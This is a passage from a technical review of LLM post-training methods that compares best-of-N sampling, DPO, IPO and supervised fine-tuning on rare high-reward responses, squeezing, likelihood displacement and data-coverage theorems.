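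Both findings can be true. The earlier lower bounds rely on small sets of responses with low probability under the reference policy and high reward. Such a set can dominate expected reward but barely changes the win rate, which is how often one response beats another. The more favourable finding therefore comes partly from a measure that gives little weight to the rare, excellent responses that matter here. Win rate seems a sensible choice for ordinary conversation, where users compare answers and quality has no natural unit. The earlier analysis is more relevant to tasks where the best response is worth far more than the next best. When rewards take only two values, the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

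The result also depends on the opponent. Many evaluations compare a model with a stronger one instead of with its own reference policy. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case, but the error term gains a factor $L$, the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for a response and the reference policy's. If the stronger model often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gives, $L$ is very large and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

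Best-of-N still gets worse under this measure when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than rejection sampling. Their rule draws $N$ responses, keeps the top $N/M$ by score, and returns one of those at random. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 100$, it returns a random one of the 100 highest-scoring responses. $M$ sets how far to trust the scores, and $N$ can grow without weakening the guarantee. They also construct cases in which the χ² approach loses arbitrarily more win rate than this rule. Even so, they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune $N$.

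None of this makes rare responses cheaper to find, as another of their results confirms. In their construction the good responses have total probability $1/M$ and reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reward model is perfect. If every draw misses the good set, the algorithm can only return an ordinary response, and its win rate falls short of the target's by exactly one half. The expected regret is therefore at least

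$$\frac12\left(1-\frac1M\right)^N.$$

Keeping it below $\delta$ takes about $M\ln(1/(2\delta))$ draws, or about 2,300 for $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound applies to every method that returns one of its own draws from the reference policy, including InferenceTimePessimism and the top-fraction rule. Finding the rare best responses with fewer draws requires sampling from a different distribution.

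## What does offline training gain from pushing down bad responses?

Training changes the distribution a model samples from, so good responses can become common instead of requiring thousands of draws each time. Offline training, the simplest kind, uses a set of responses that the developer collects once. Best-of-N training, RWR and Pref-FT only raise the probability of good responses in this set, while DPO and IPO also use a negative gradient to lower the probability of bad ones. Tajwar and colleagues found that, offline, the methods with a negative gradient did better where the best responses were rare under the reference policy. Where the best responses were already common, the advantage mostly shrank or disappeared.

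### Where supervised training stops

Methods that only raise likelihoods share one form of loss. For a single prompt, let $F(y) \ge 0$ be the weight that a method gives to response $y$. Then

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[F(y)\ln\pi(y)\right] = Z\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi) + \text{constant}, \qquad \tilde\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,F(y)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of $\tilde\pi$ sum to one and the constant doesn't depend on $\pi$. Training therefore minimises a forward KL, and its target $\tilde\pi$ is the reference policy reweighted by $F$. Once the model produces the selected responses in the right proportions, the average gradient is zero and training has nothing more to teach.

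Pref-FT's target can be very close to the reference policy. Suppose both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and the labels are always correct. Pref-FT then trains on the better of two draws, so its target is the best-of-2 distribution, whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.19 nats. If excellent responses have a total probability of 0.1% under the reference, their probability is 0.2% under Pref-FT's target and 1% under the target of best-of-10 training. Under DPO's target, it is 96% with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1 between excellent and other responses.

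RWR can also have a distant target, since the developer can make its weights as steep as they like. But its loss gives no weight to responses that were never sampled, so these can become more likely only if the network generalises from similar responses that were.

DPO's loss has no comparable stopping point on a pair that appears once with one label. It keeps falling as long as training widens the gap between the two responses.

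### A toy problem with a known reward

Tajwar and colleagues built a bandit problem, a task with a single decision and an immediate reward, to compare the methods without errors from a faulty reward model. The prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response is ten tokens from the same vocabulary. Each token has a known reward, and the response's reward is the average over its tokens. The policy is a transformer with 0.9 million parameters.

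The reference policy favours tokens near number 15, with a long tail towards higher numbers. There are two versions of the reward:

$$R_1(a)=e^{-((a-70)/10)^2}, \qquad R_2(a)=e^{-((a-20)/10)^2}.$$

The peak of $R_2$ is close to the most likely tokens under the reference model. The peak of $R_1$ is in the tail, although its best token is still about one-ninth as likely as the most likely token. Responses that score well on $R_1$ are rare mainly because they need ten good tokens at once. Based on the published formulas, a token drawn from the reference model scores above 0.5 on $R_1$ about 3 to 5% of the time, depending on how draws outside the token range are handled. The chance that all ten tokens score above 0.5 is below one in a trillion for $R_1$ and at least one in two million for $R_2$.

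Best-of-N training, RWR and IPO all learned offline from samples of the reference policy, ten per prompt. A fourth method added a negative term to best-of-N training:

$$-\ln\pi(y_{\text{best}}) + \beta\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\ln\pi(y_j),$$

usually with $\beta = 1$. This loss can fall without limit as the losing responses approach zero probability, so the experimenters applied the negative term only to responses whose probability was still above a threshold.

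On $R_1$, IPO had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than best-of-N training and RWR. Adding the negative term to best-of-N training greatly improved it on both rewards and closed the gap to IPO. IPO's lead over RWR was smaller on $R_2$. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N training beat IPO on $R_2$, so a negative gradient does not always help, even offline.

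The methods with a negative gradient also moved further from the reference, so it is hard to tell whether they learned more from the data or had a more distant target, particularly as the settings were not matched. Best-of-10 can be at most 1.40 nats from the reference. By a rough calculation, the average $R_1$ reward, out of a maximum of 1, is 0.03 to 0.05 under the reference policy and only 0.1 to 0.2 for the best of ten draws, so even a perfect copy of best-of-10 would have scored badly.

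IPO's target was not much further from the reference. With $\tau = 0.05$ and unlimited data, its ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of a response at rank $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{20u}$. This policy is 2.0 nats from the reference, about as far as best-of-20, and its expected reward should also be below 0.3. Yet offline IPO reached an average reward of 0.82, which requires moving roughly 25 to 30 nats from the reference. It went far past its ideal policy, and the extra movement happened to raise the reward.

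A plausible explanation is that the network attributed the preferences to individual tokens. Most sampled responses contain few good tokens or none. IPO's loss targets a log-odds gap of 10 nats between the winner and the loser of each pair, even if they differ only in one good token. A network that attributes the whole gap to that token makes it about 22,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives, and does so at all ten positions. Responses full of good tokens then dominate the network's output, although the dataset contained no such responses. This works because the reward is a sum of separate contributions. If good tokens were valuable only in a particular combination, the same generalisation could favour responses with low reward.

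### Length tasks and real preference data

The next experiments used language models with artificial rewards based on response length. The reference model's typical response length was 203.

| Task | Preferred response | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | the shorter one | similar to the reference model's output |
| Mode Length | the one closer to 203 | similar to the reference model's output |
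| Skew Length | the shorter one | 95% cut to a random, usually short length; 5% ordinary samples |

The best responses are rare under the reference policy in Min Length and Skew Length but typical in Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO shortened responses much more than Pref-FT or offline RWR in the first two cases, while the three methods performed about equally in Mode Length.

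Offline DPO reached an average length of 1.0 in Min Length, even though the data resembled the reference model's output and the model could not try shorter answers during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes offline preference optimisation as usually reshaping behaviour that the model can already produce. That is probably true of most applications, but here DPO moved far into the tail of the reference model's distribution. Length is unusually easy to extrapolate because every pair trains the model to stop sooner. A dataset of mediocre proofs may not indicate as clearly how to write a correct one.

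In Skew Length, offline DPO levelled off at an average length of 11.8, with a spread of 14.0. This was far below 203 but above the ideal length of zero.

The comparison on more realistic data had two parts. The first used Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. The reference model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate "gold" reward model chose between them in place of human judges. The second used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both, DPO improved the gold reward over the reference model by more than Pref-FT did.

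The published settings list five learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for DPO, but only four learning rates for Pref-FT. The extra tuning options could explain a small difference, but probably not the pattern across tasks, because RWR had as many settings as DPO and still did worse on length.

Pref-FT raised the likelihood of both preferred and rejected held-out responses, although it trained only on preferred ones, and the gap between them stayed close to zero. DPO widened the gap on both datasets, but on AlpacaFarm it lowered the likelihood of both kinds of response, so some of the probability moved to other responses.

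Two responses to the same prompt share features such as topic, format and many of their words. Supervised training on the better response teaches the model these shared features along with the ones that set it apart. When training compares the two responses, the shared features largely cancel, so the model learns mainly from the differences.

### Does a mode-seeking loss reach rare responses faster?

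Tajwar and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why on-policy sampling and negative gradients both help. Forward KL is "mode-covering" because it heavily penalises a policy for missing any response that is likely under the target distribution. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because it lets the policy concentrate on some of the target's modes, or peaks, and ignore others. They argue that mode-seeking losses move probability faster, which matters because developers stop training before it converges.

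The first step is to classify the methods by the KL divergence they minimise. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to the optimal policy $\pi^*$, as the derivation of $\pi^*$ implies. The first lemma extends this to on-policy best-of-N training and RWR, but its proof gives no justification for the claim that they optimise the same objective. Offline supervised methods minimise a forward KL, by the identity given earlier. Offline DPO and IPO minimise neither, so they need a separate argument.

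That argument looks at one small training step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\ln\pi(y_w)$ and $\ln\pi(y_l)$ with respect to the model's parameters. Adding a negative term with weight $c_2$ changes the growth of the gap between the two log-probabilities by an amount proportional to

$$c_2\left(\|g_l\|^2 - g_l\cdot g_w\right).$$

This is positive unless the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is shorter. The lemma proves that a suitable rejected response always exists, not that the pairs in a real dataset are suitable. The negative term raises the probability of the preferred response only if $g_l\cdot g_w$ is negative, meaning that a step that makes the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one more likely.

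This condition can easily fail for rare responses. Suppose a model has three possible answers, each with an adjustable score. The usual answer has probability 0.998, and the winner and loser of a pair have 0.001 each. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| | Winner | Loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the winner only | +1.99η | +0.99η | +1.0η |
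| Raise the winner, lower the loser | +1.0η | −1.0η | +2.0η |

The negative term doubles the growth of the gap between winner and loser but halves the growth of the winner. The first row also reproduces the behaviour of Pref-FT, which made both responses more likely. In this example, training on the winner alone takes probability from the usual answer, and some of it goes to the loser. The contrastive step leaves the usual answer's probability unchanged. So the negative gradient separates the pair better, but it doesn't make a rare winner common any sooner.

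The second half of the argument compares forward and reverse KL directly. Let $p(y)$ be the current probability of a response and $q(y)$ its target, again with an independent score for each response. One gradient step gives

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p(y)} = \eta\left(q(y)-p(y)\right)+c,$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p(y)} = \eta\,p(y)\left[\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]+c',$$

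where $c$ and $c'$ are the same for every response. The important difference is the factor $p(y)$ in front of the reverse-KL update. It makes the update tiny for a response that the model almost never gives.

Suppose two responses each have a target probability of 0.5, and the first currently has probability 0.001. In one step, forward KL raises the first response's log-probability relative to the second by about 0.998η, while reverse KL raises it by 0.014η, about one-seventieth as much. A more extreme target does not help at the start. The next table gives the same quantity for a target of 0.99.

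| Current probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.98η | 0.02η |
| 0.01 | 1.96η | 0.18η |
| 0.1 | 1.78η | 1.22η |
| 0.5 | 0.98η | 2.30η |
| 0.9 | 0.18η | 0.43η |

Reverse KL raises the response's probability faster than forward KL only after that probability has reached about 0.16. With very small steps, reverse KL takes around twelve times as long as forward KL to raise it from 0.001 to 0.5.

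The theorem that Tajwar and colleagues derive from these updates is compatible with this because it covers other situations. In its first case, two responses are equally likely but have different targets, and reverse KL separates them faster. The proof requires their current probability to exceed a value between the two targets, so it excludes a response that is far below its target. In the second case, two responses have the same target, well above their current probabilities, and reverse KL favours the more likely one over the rarer one. In the third, both are far above their common target, and reverse KL cuts the more likely one faster. This supports the claim that mode-seeking losses are good at removing common bad responses, which is useful but different from making rare good ones more likely.

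Forward KL's fast start is also mostly theoretical, because the update requires the target probability $q(y)$ or samples from the target. Ten draws from the reference policy contain a one-in-a-thousand response about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the estimated target is zero, and the forward-KL step pushes the response down. Reverse KL, estimated from the policy's own samples, has the same difficulty at the start, because the policy seldom produces the response either. With independent scores, both directions of KL need to find the response first.

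Offline DPO avoided this in the length tasks by generalising from comparisons between ordinary responses. The theorem rules out such generalisation because it gives every response its own score. Real networks share parameters between responses, which seems a more likely source of DPO's advantage than the speed of reverse KL.

### Distilling best-of-N, with and without losers

A fairer test would give all the losses the same target. Best-of-N distillation comes close, since it trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-N sampling would produce after $N$ draws.

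Gui and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt from Pythia-2.8B and kept the best and the worst. A reward model supplied both the rankings and the final evaluation. They compared supervised training on the best response with an IPO loss on the best-worst pair, and a weighted sum of the two that they call BoNBoN. To make the IPO loss aim at best-of-N, they derived the right gap for it. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, so it widens the log-odds between the best and worst draws by $(N-1)(\ln u_{\text{best}}-\ln u_{\text{worst}})$. On average this is

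$$(N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right),$$

or about 18.1 nats for $N = 8$. There is no free setting left to tune in the IPO part.

Supervised training on the best responses improved only marginally on the reference model. A perfect copy of best-of-8 would beat the reference model in 89% of comparisons, so supervised training did badly partly because it fell far short of its target, and not only because that target was close to the reference model. The IPO loss used the data much more efficiently, but it fixes only the difference between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses. The model can therefore satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the losing response's log-probability falls further. In practice, the model shifted probability towards very long responses.

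BoNBoN corrected this by keeping the supervised term, which holds up the likelihood of the best response. It had a better trade-off between win rate and unwanted change than either loss alone, or than ordinary DPO and IPO. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average response length. This is fairly direct evidence that losing responses carry useful information, but that a training loss should not rely on them alone. It provides little evidence about rare responses, however, because best-of-8 can make a response at most eight times as likely, and win rate barely distinguishes a good response from an excellent one.

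*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same target but samples new responses during training, so the method isn't offline. It shows that, apart from a correction for duplicate draws, best-of-N is the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward $\ln u$ with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, because $u^{N-1} = e^{(N-1)\ln u}$. This reward penalises bad responses far more than it distinguishes among good ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.6 to the reward, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th adds 0.009. A large $N$ compensates by making $\beta$ very small.

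One experiment compared forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mixture of the two on a summarisation task, with $N$ of 4, 8 and 16. Forward KL amounts to supervised training on best-of-N samples, and reverse KL to a policy gradient with $\ln u$ as the reward. The mixture came close to the target in both directions of KL. It also matched reverse KL on the average log rank of the model's responses, while forward KL alone did worse. Because all three objectives had the same target, this again suggests that supervised training loses some performance in practice. But the reverse-KL runs also learned from the policy's own samples, so we can't attribute the difference to negative gradients alone.

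Repeating distillation can also overcome the limit of a small $N$. Best-of-N applied to a policy that already imitates best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-$N^2$ from the original reference. Sessa and colleagues therefore distil best-of-2 or best-of-4 repeatedly, starting each round from the previous round's model. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024. In their experiments, training with a fixed $N$ levelled off early, while the repeated version kept improving. Each round needs new samples from the updated model, which a fixed dataset can't supply.

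### When positive examples are enough

Supervised training looks much better if good responses come from outside the reference policy. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, a theoretical study by Seamus, Raman and colleagues (AISTATS 2026), compares two methods for generating strings of zeros and ones. The first trains a new model on good strings. The second learns a reward model and uses it to choose among strings from the unchanged base model.

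When the model class contains a correct solution, supervised training learns faster than best-of-N because longer responses slow it down less. Otherwise, best-of-N can learn faster, and the kind of advantage depends on what the model class lacks. The study has no experiments, and the bit strings it analyses are very different from prose. Still, its results suggest that supervised training did poorly in the earlier comparisons in large part because its examples were only the better of a few draws from the reference.

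Training on fresh samples also helps. RAFT repeatedly samples from the current model and trains only on the responses that earn a positive reward, such as correct solutions. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores each response against the average of its group, so below-average responses get a negative gradient. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found RAFT to be competitive with both GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks. They traced GRPO's main advantage to its discarding prompts for which every sampled response is wrong, rather than to its reward normalisation. Those prompts include the ones where correct answers are rarest, so neither method learns much from them.

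*PhysProver* (2026), on automatic theorem proving for physics, reports a weaker test with a similar result. Running GRPO after RAFT on the same prompts left overall accuracy unchanged at 35.6%. The model may already have learned what it could from those prompts during RAFT, so this doesn't show that the two methods would perform equally well from the same starting model.

Other experiments have removed the negative or positive part from a method that normally uses both. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) compares GRPO with a variant that ignores responses scoring below the group average. The negative part reduced the gain in likelihood of correct answers on some questions and increased it on others. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which covers offline DPO, removing the negative part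 early in training lowered win rates, and so did removing the positive part later. The proposed explanation is that each part restrains the other, which fits the BoNBoN result.

DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response, including tokens that would be useful in a good one. *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps the negative gradient but weakens the penalty on tokens whose gradients agree with those of the preferred response. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, it scored on average 0.97 points above standard DPO and 0.65 above the best of the other methods tested.

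The average gain is modest, but the results at small $\beta$ matter more for rare responses. As $\beta$ fell, standard DPO got sharply worse, while *GAW-PO* continued to improve. In the one-in-a-thousand example with a reward gap of 1, excellent responses dominate the optimal policy only when $\beta$ is about 0.1 or less. DPO may therefore become unreliable at the small values of $\beta$ that rare targets require.

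## What must the preference data cover for offline DPO?

The DPO loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each preference pair, so it can leave the probability of responses outside the data undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, so the preference pairs compare only the first two. People prefer the first in 75% of comparisons. With β = 1, any policy that makes the first response three times as likely as the second minimises the loss. The optimal policy, (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the policy (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) both do this and have the same loss of 0.56 nats per pair, but the second policy gives the third response, which nobody has judged, 60% of the time.

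Almost every response a language model can give is like the third one, in that the preference pairs don't include it. A dataset typically contains two responses to a prompt, while there are about $10^{940}$ possible 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. When DPO takes probability away from a rejected response, the pairs don't determine where it goes. That depends on the network, the optimiser and the features that responses share.

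### When both responses in a pair become less likely

DPO often lowers the likelihood of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. In a bandit problem where both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues found that this depended on dataset size. With few prompts, offline IPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. With many prompts, both fell and the probability moved to responses outside the dataset.

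Their language-model experiments also gave mixed results. On AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely. With the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and only the rejected ones less likely. They suggest that the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair differ more in meaning, since one may come from GPT-4 and the other from GPT-3.5, and that the larger model has enough capacity to treat them differently. This is plausible, but the two runs differed in model, dataset and reference policy, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

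Part of the fall can be simple arithmetic. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the reference policy matched the distribution of those responses exactly, their average change in log-likelihood under any new policy would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0,$$

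so any movement away from the reference would lower it. Tajwar and colleagues discuss this argument, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others. They point out that the match is rarely exact and that the likelihoods fall anyway, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The likelihood of the preferred responses can fall even when tuning succeeds. In the one-in-a-thousand example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy cuts the share of ordinary responses from 99.9% to about 4%. If the dataset contained only ordinary responses, successful tuning would make every one of them about 23 times less likely. So when the best responses are missing from the data, the likelihood of the preferred responses is a poor measure of progress, and it matters more which responses gain the lost probability.

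### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, the lost probability often goes to whatever output was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities.

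Take a set of responses with probabilities $p_i$ and an independent score for each. One gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected response $l$ changes the log-probability of every other response $i$ by

$$\eta\left(p_i + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\right).$$

If one response dominates, the sum of squares is large, so when $p_l$ is small, only the dominant response is likely enough to gain probability. The table shows the effect of pushing down a rare or a common response.

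| Response | Probability | Change when D is pushed down | Change when A is pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.15η | −0.06η |
| B | 0.10 | −0.55η | +0.24η |
| C | 0.09 | −0.56η | +0.23η |
| D | 0.01 | −1.64η | +0.15η |

Suppose B is the excellent response. Penalising the common response A makes B more likely, but penalising the rare response D makes B less likely, even though B is not in the update. Penalising rare responses therefore hinders tuning towards a low-density region, because the good responses there are among those that lose probability.

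DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel the squeezing effect. If both responses were single tokens with independent scores, the two pushes would cancel on every other token. They cancel less in longer responses. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts their later tokens from different preceding text, so the downward push on a rejected token has no matching upward push in the same context. Shared parameters can then carry the change to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing is more complicated in full language models than in the softmax calculation.

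The DPO loss gives all pairs equal weight at the start of training, even those whose rejected response already has a probability of only one in a million, and the weight declines slowly. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must rise 46 nats above their reference value before the weight drops to 1%. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to these "easy negatives", whose gradient can remain disproportionately large and noisy even though the loss is small.

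To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the likelihood of the paired responses and of others outside the training data, such as rephrasings. All of these became less likely during offline DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses rose during supervised training, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that the concentration of probability on these tokens may explain why tuned models sometimes repeat phrases.

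The remedy was to run supervised training on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3, and after six epochs it won 67% and 54%. The judges' results differ enough to make the size of the gain uncertain, but training on worse responses first did, surprisingly, help.

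Squeezing comes from the negative gradient and the softmax, so it can also occur when training doesn't use a fixed dataset. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which samples responses from the current policy, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. However, these responses are less likely than those in a fixed dataset to be ones the policy would almost never generate.

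### Pairs that are too similar

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes a second cause, which can arise even when the rejected response is common. The paper defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

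They showed that the preferred answer can lose probability even with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the answers that became more likely included "No" and "Never". Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but mostly raised the probability of other spellings of "yes". Each figure averages the largest drop over ten runs with different prompts. Each run used only one prompt, so competition between training examples can't be the cause.

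A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector. As an invented example, suppose these vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). A DPO step on a pair where "No" is preferred to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (1, −1). This changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never".

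The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires. But "Never" is the more strongly negative word, so moving away from it also means moving towards "Yes". If the starting probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.13 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "Never", a small step of size $\eta$ would lower the log-probability of "No" by $0.22\eta$ and raise that of "Yes" by $1.78\eta$.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

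$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

with higher values indicating more similar responses. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring subsets, they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect, so the relevant similarity is in how the model represents the responses and may not be visible in the text.

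In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as preferred over compliant responses, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. Since the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the training was meant only to increase it. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented the fall.

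The pairs came from the models being trained, so coverage was high in Tajwar and colleagues' narrow sense. The rejected refusals were also ordinary outputs, so squeezing is unlikely to be the main cause. The data mostly lacked comparisons between refusing and complying. Adequate coverage therefore requires informative contrasts as well as typical responses.

### How much coverage a guarantee requires

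Song and colleagues ask what the data must cover for DPO to be reliable in principle. They assume that the reference policy generates the preference pairs, and they distinguish two conditions.

Global coverage means that no policy gives any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times its probability under the reference policy. This includes policies that always give the same bizarre answer, so the reference policy must give every response at least some minimum probability. Local coverage requires a similar limit, $C_{\varepsilon}$, only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$ nats.

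Their first result, Proposition 4.1, assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's output. Preference pairs can't strictly guarantee this, because they provide information only about differences in reward. Even so, if global coverage fails, some policy that meets the assumption has an objective value of minus infinity.

The three responses from the beginning of this section are enough to show it. Let β = 1 and let the true rewards of the first two be $\ln 1.5$ and $\ln 0.5$, or about 0.41 and −0.69. The optimal policy is then (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the normalising constant $Z$ equals 1. Now suppose that DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.1, a mean squared error of only 0.01. Both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$:

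| Response | Reference | Optimum | DPO with an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.679 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

The probabilities must add up to one, so the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. The reference policy assigns that response zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite. The first response is still exactly three times as likely as the second, so this problem can't be detected from the preference pairs.

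A smaller β makes this worse. An error of $\delta$ in both rewards leaves a fraction $1-e^{-\delta/\beta}$ of the probability unaccounted for. For an error of 0.1, that fraction is 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. But DPO needs a small β to make rare responses common.

Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even when training minimises its loss exactly. Both results show that a bad solution exists, but not that training will reach it.

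Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, with global coverage, the gap between DPO's objective value and the optimum is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward. Theorem 4.2 gives the same kind of bound for standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a reward model and then trains the policy on-policy. This bound contains $C_{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest absolute reward that the reward model can output.

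The separation between the methods depends on $R'$ being finite, because RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during on-policy training. DPO's implicit reward, by contrast, grows without bound as a response becomes more likely relative to the reference.

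### What the theorems mean for a real model

A language model with a softmax output gives every response nonzero probability, so global coverage always holds formally. Suppose the reference policy gives the third response a probability of one in a million instead of zero. The faulty DPO policy then has a reverse KL of about 1.1 nats rather than infinity, compared with 0.13 for the optimum, but it still gives an unjudged response almost 10% of the time. The mistake barely affects the average reward error because the reference policy almost never produces that response. By contrast, RLHF with rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 1 could raise the response's probability at most $e^2$-fold, to about seven in a million.

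The theorems give no useful numbers here. With $10^{940}$ possible responses, the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-940}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{940}$. The local coverage constant $C_{\varepsilon}$ is hardly better, at about $10^{937}$, because a policy within 2 nats of the reference can still give that response a probability of almost 0.001. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL can allow exponentially large probability ratios, which is why they assume that $C_{\varepsilon}$ is reasonably small.

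Applying the reward bound directly gives a more informative limit. The optimal policy for a reward between $-R'$ and $R'$ can't make any response more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. This factor can replace $C_{\varepsilon}$ in the proof of Theorem 4.2 if the true reward has the same bounds. With $R' = 1$, it is 7.4 when β = 1 and 485 million when β = 0.1. The protection is therefore strong when tuning stays close to the reference policy, but weak when it has to make very rare responses common.

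Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the policy optimiser has already found the exact maximum, so it does not account for the search needed to get there. It shows how reverse-KL regularisation can keep a policy away from bad responses that nobody has judged, but it does not show that on-policy sampling will find rare good ones.

### When shared features make up for missing responses

DPO can still make a good response more likely when the preference data doesn't include it. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. Each response has two features, and both its reward and the policy's score for it are weighted sums of those features.

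The paper gives the reward weights as (10, 1), but these would make the first response the best, and the dataset contains that response. The argument works if the weights are (1, 10):

| Response | Features | Reward | In the data? | Reference | After DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| Second | (½, ½) | 5.5 | yes | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| Third | (0, 1) | 10 | no | 0.333 | 0.989 |

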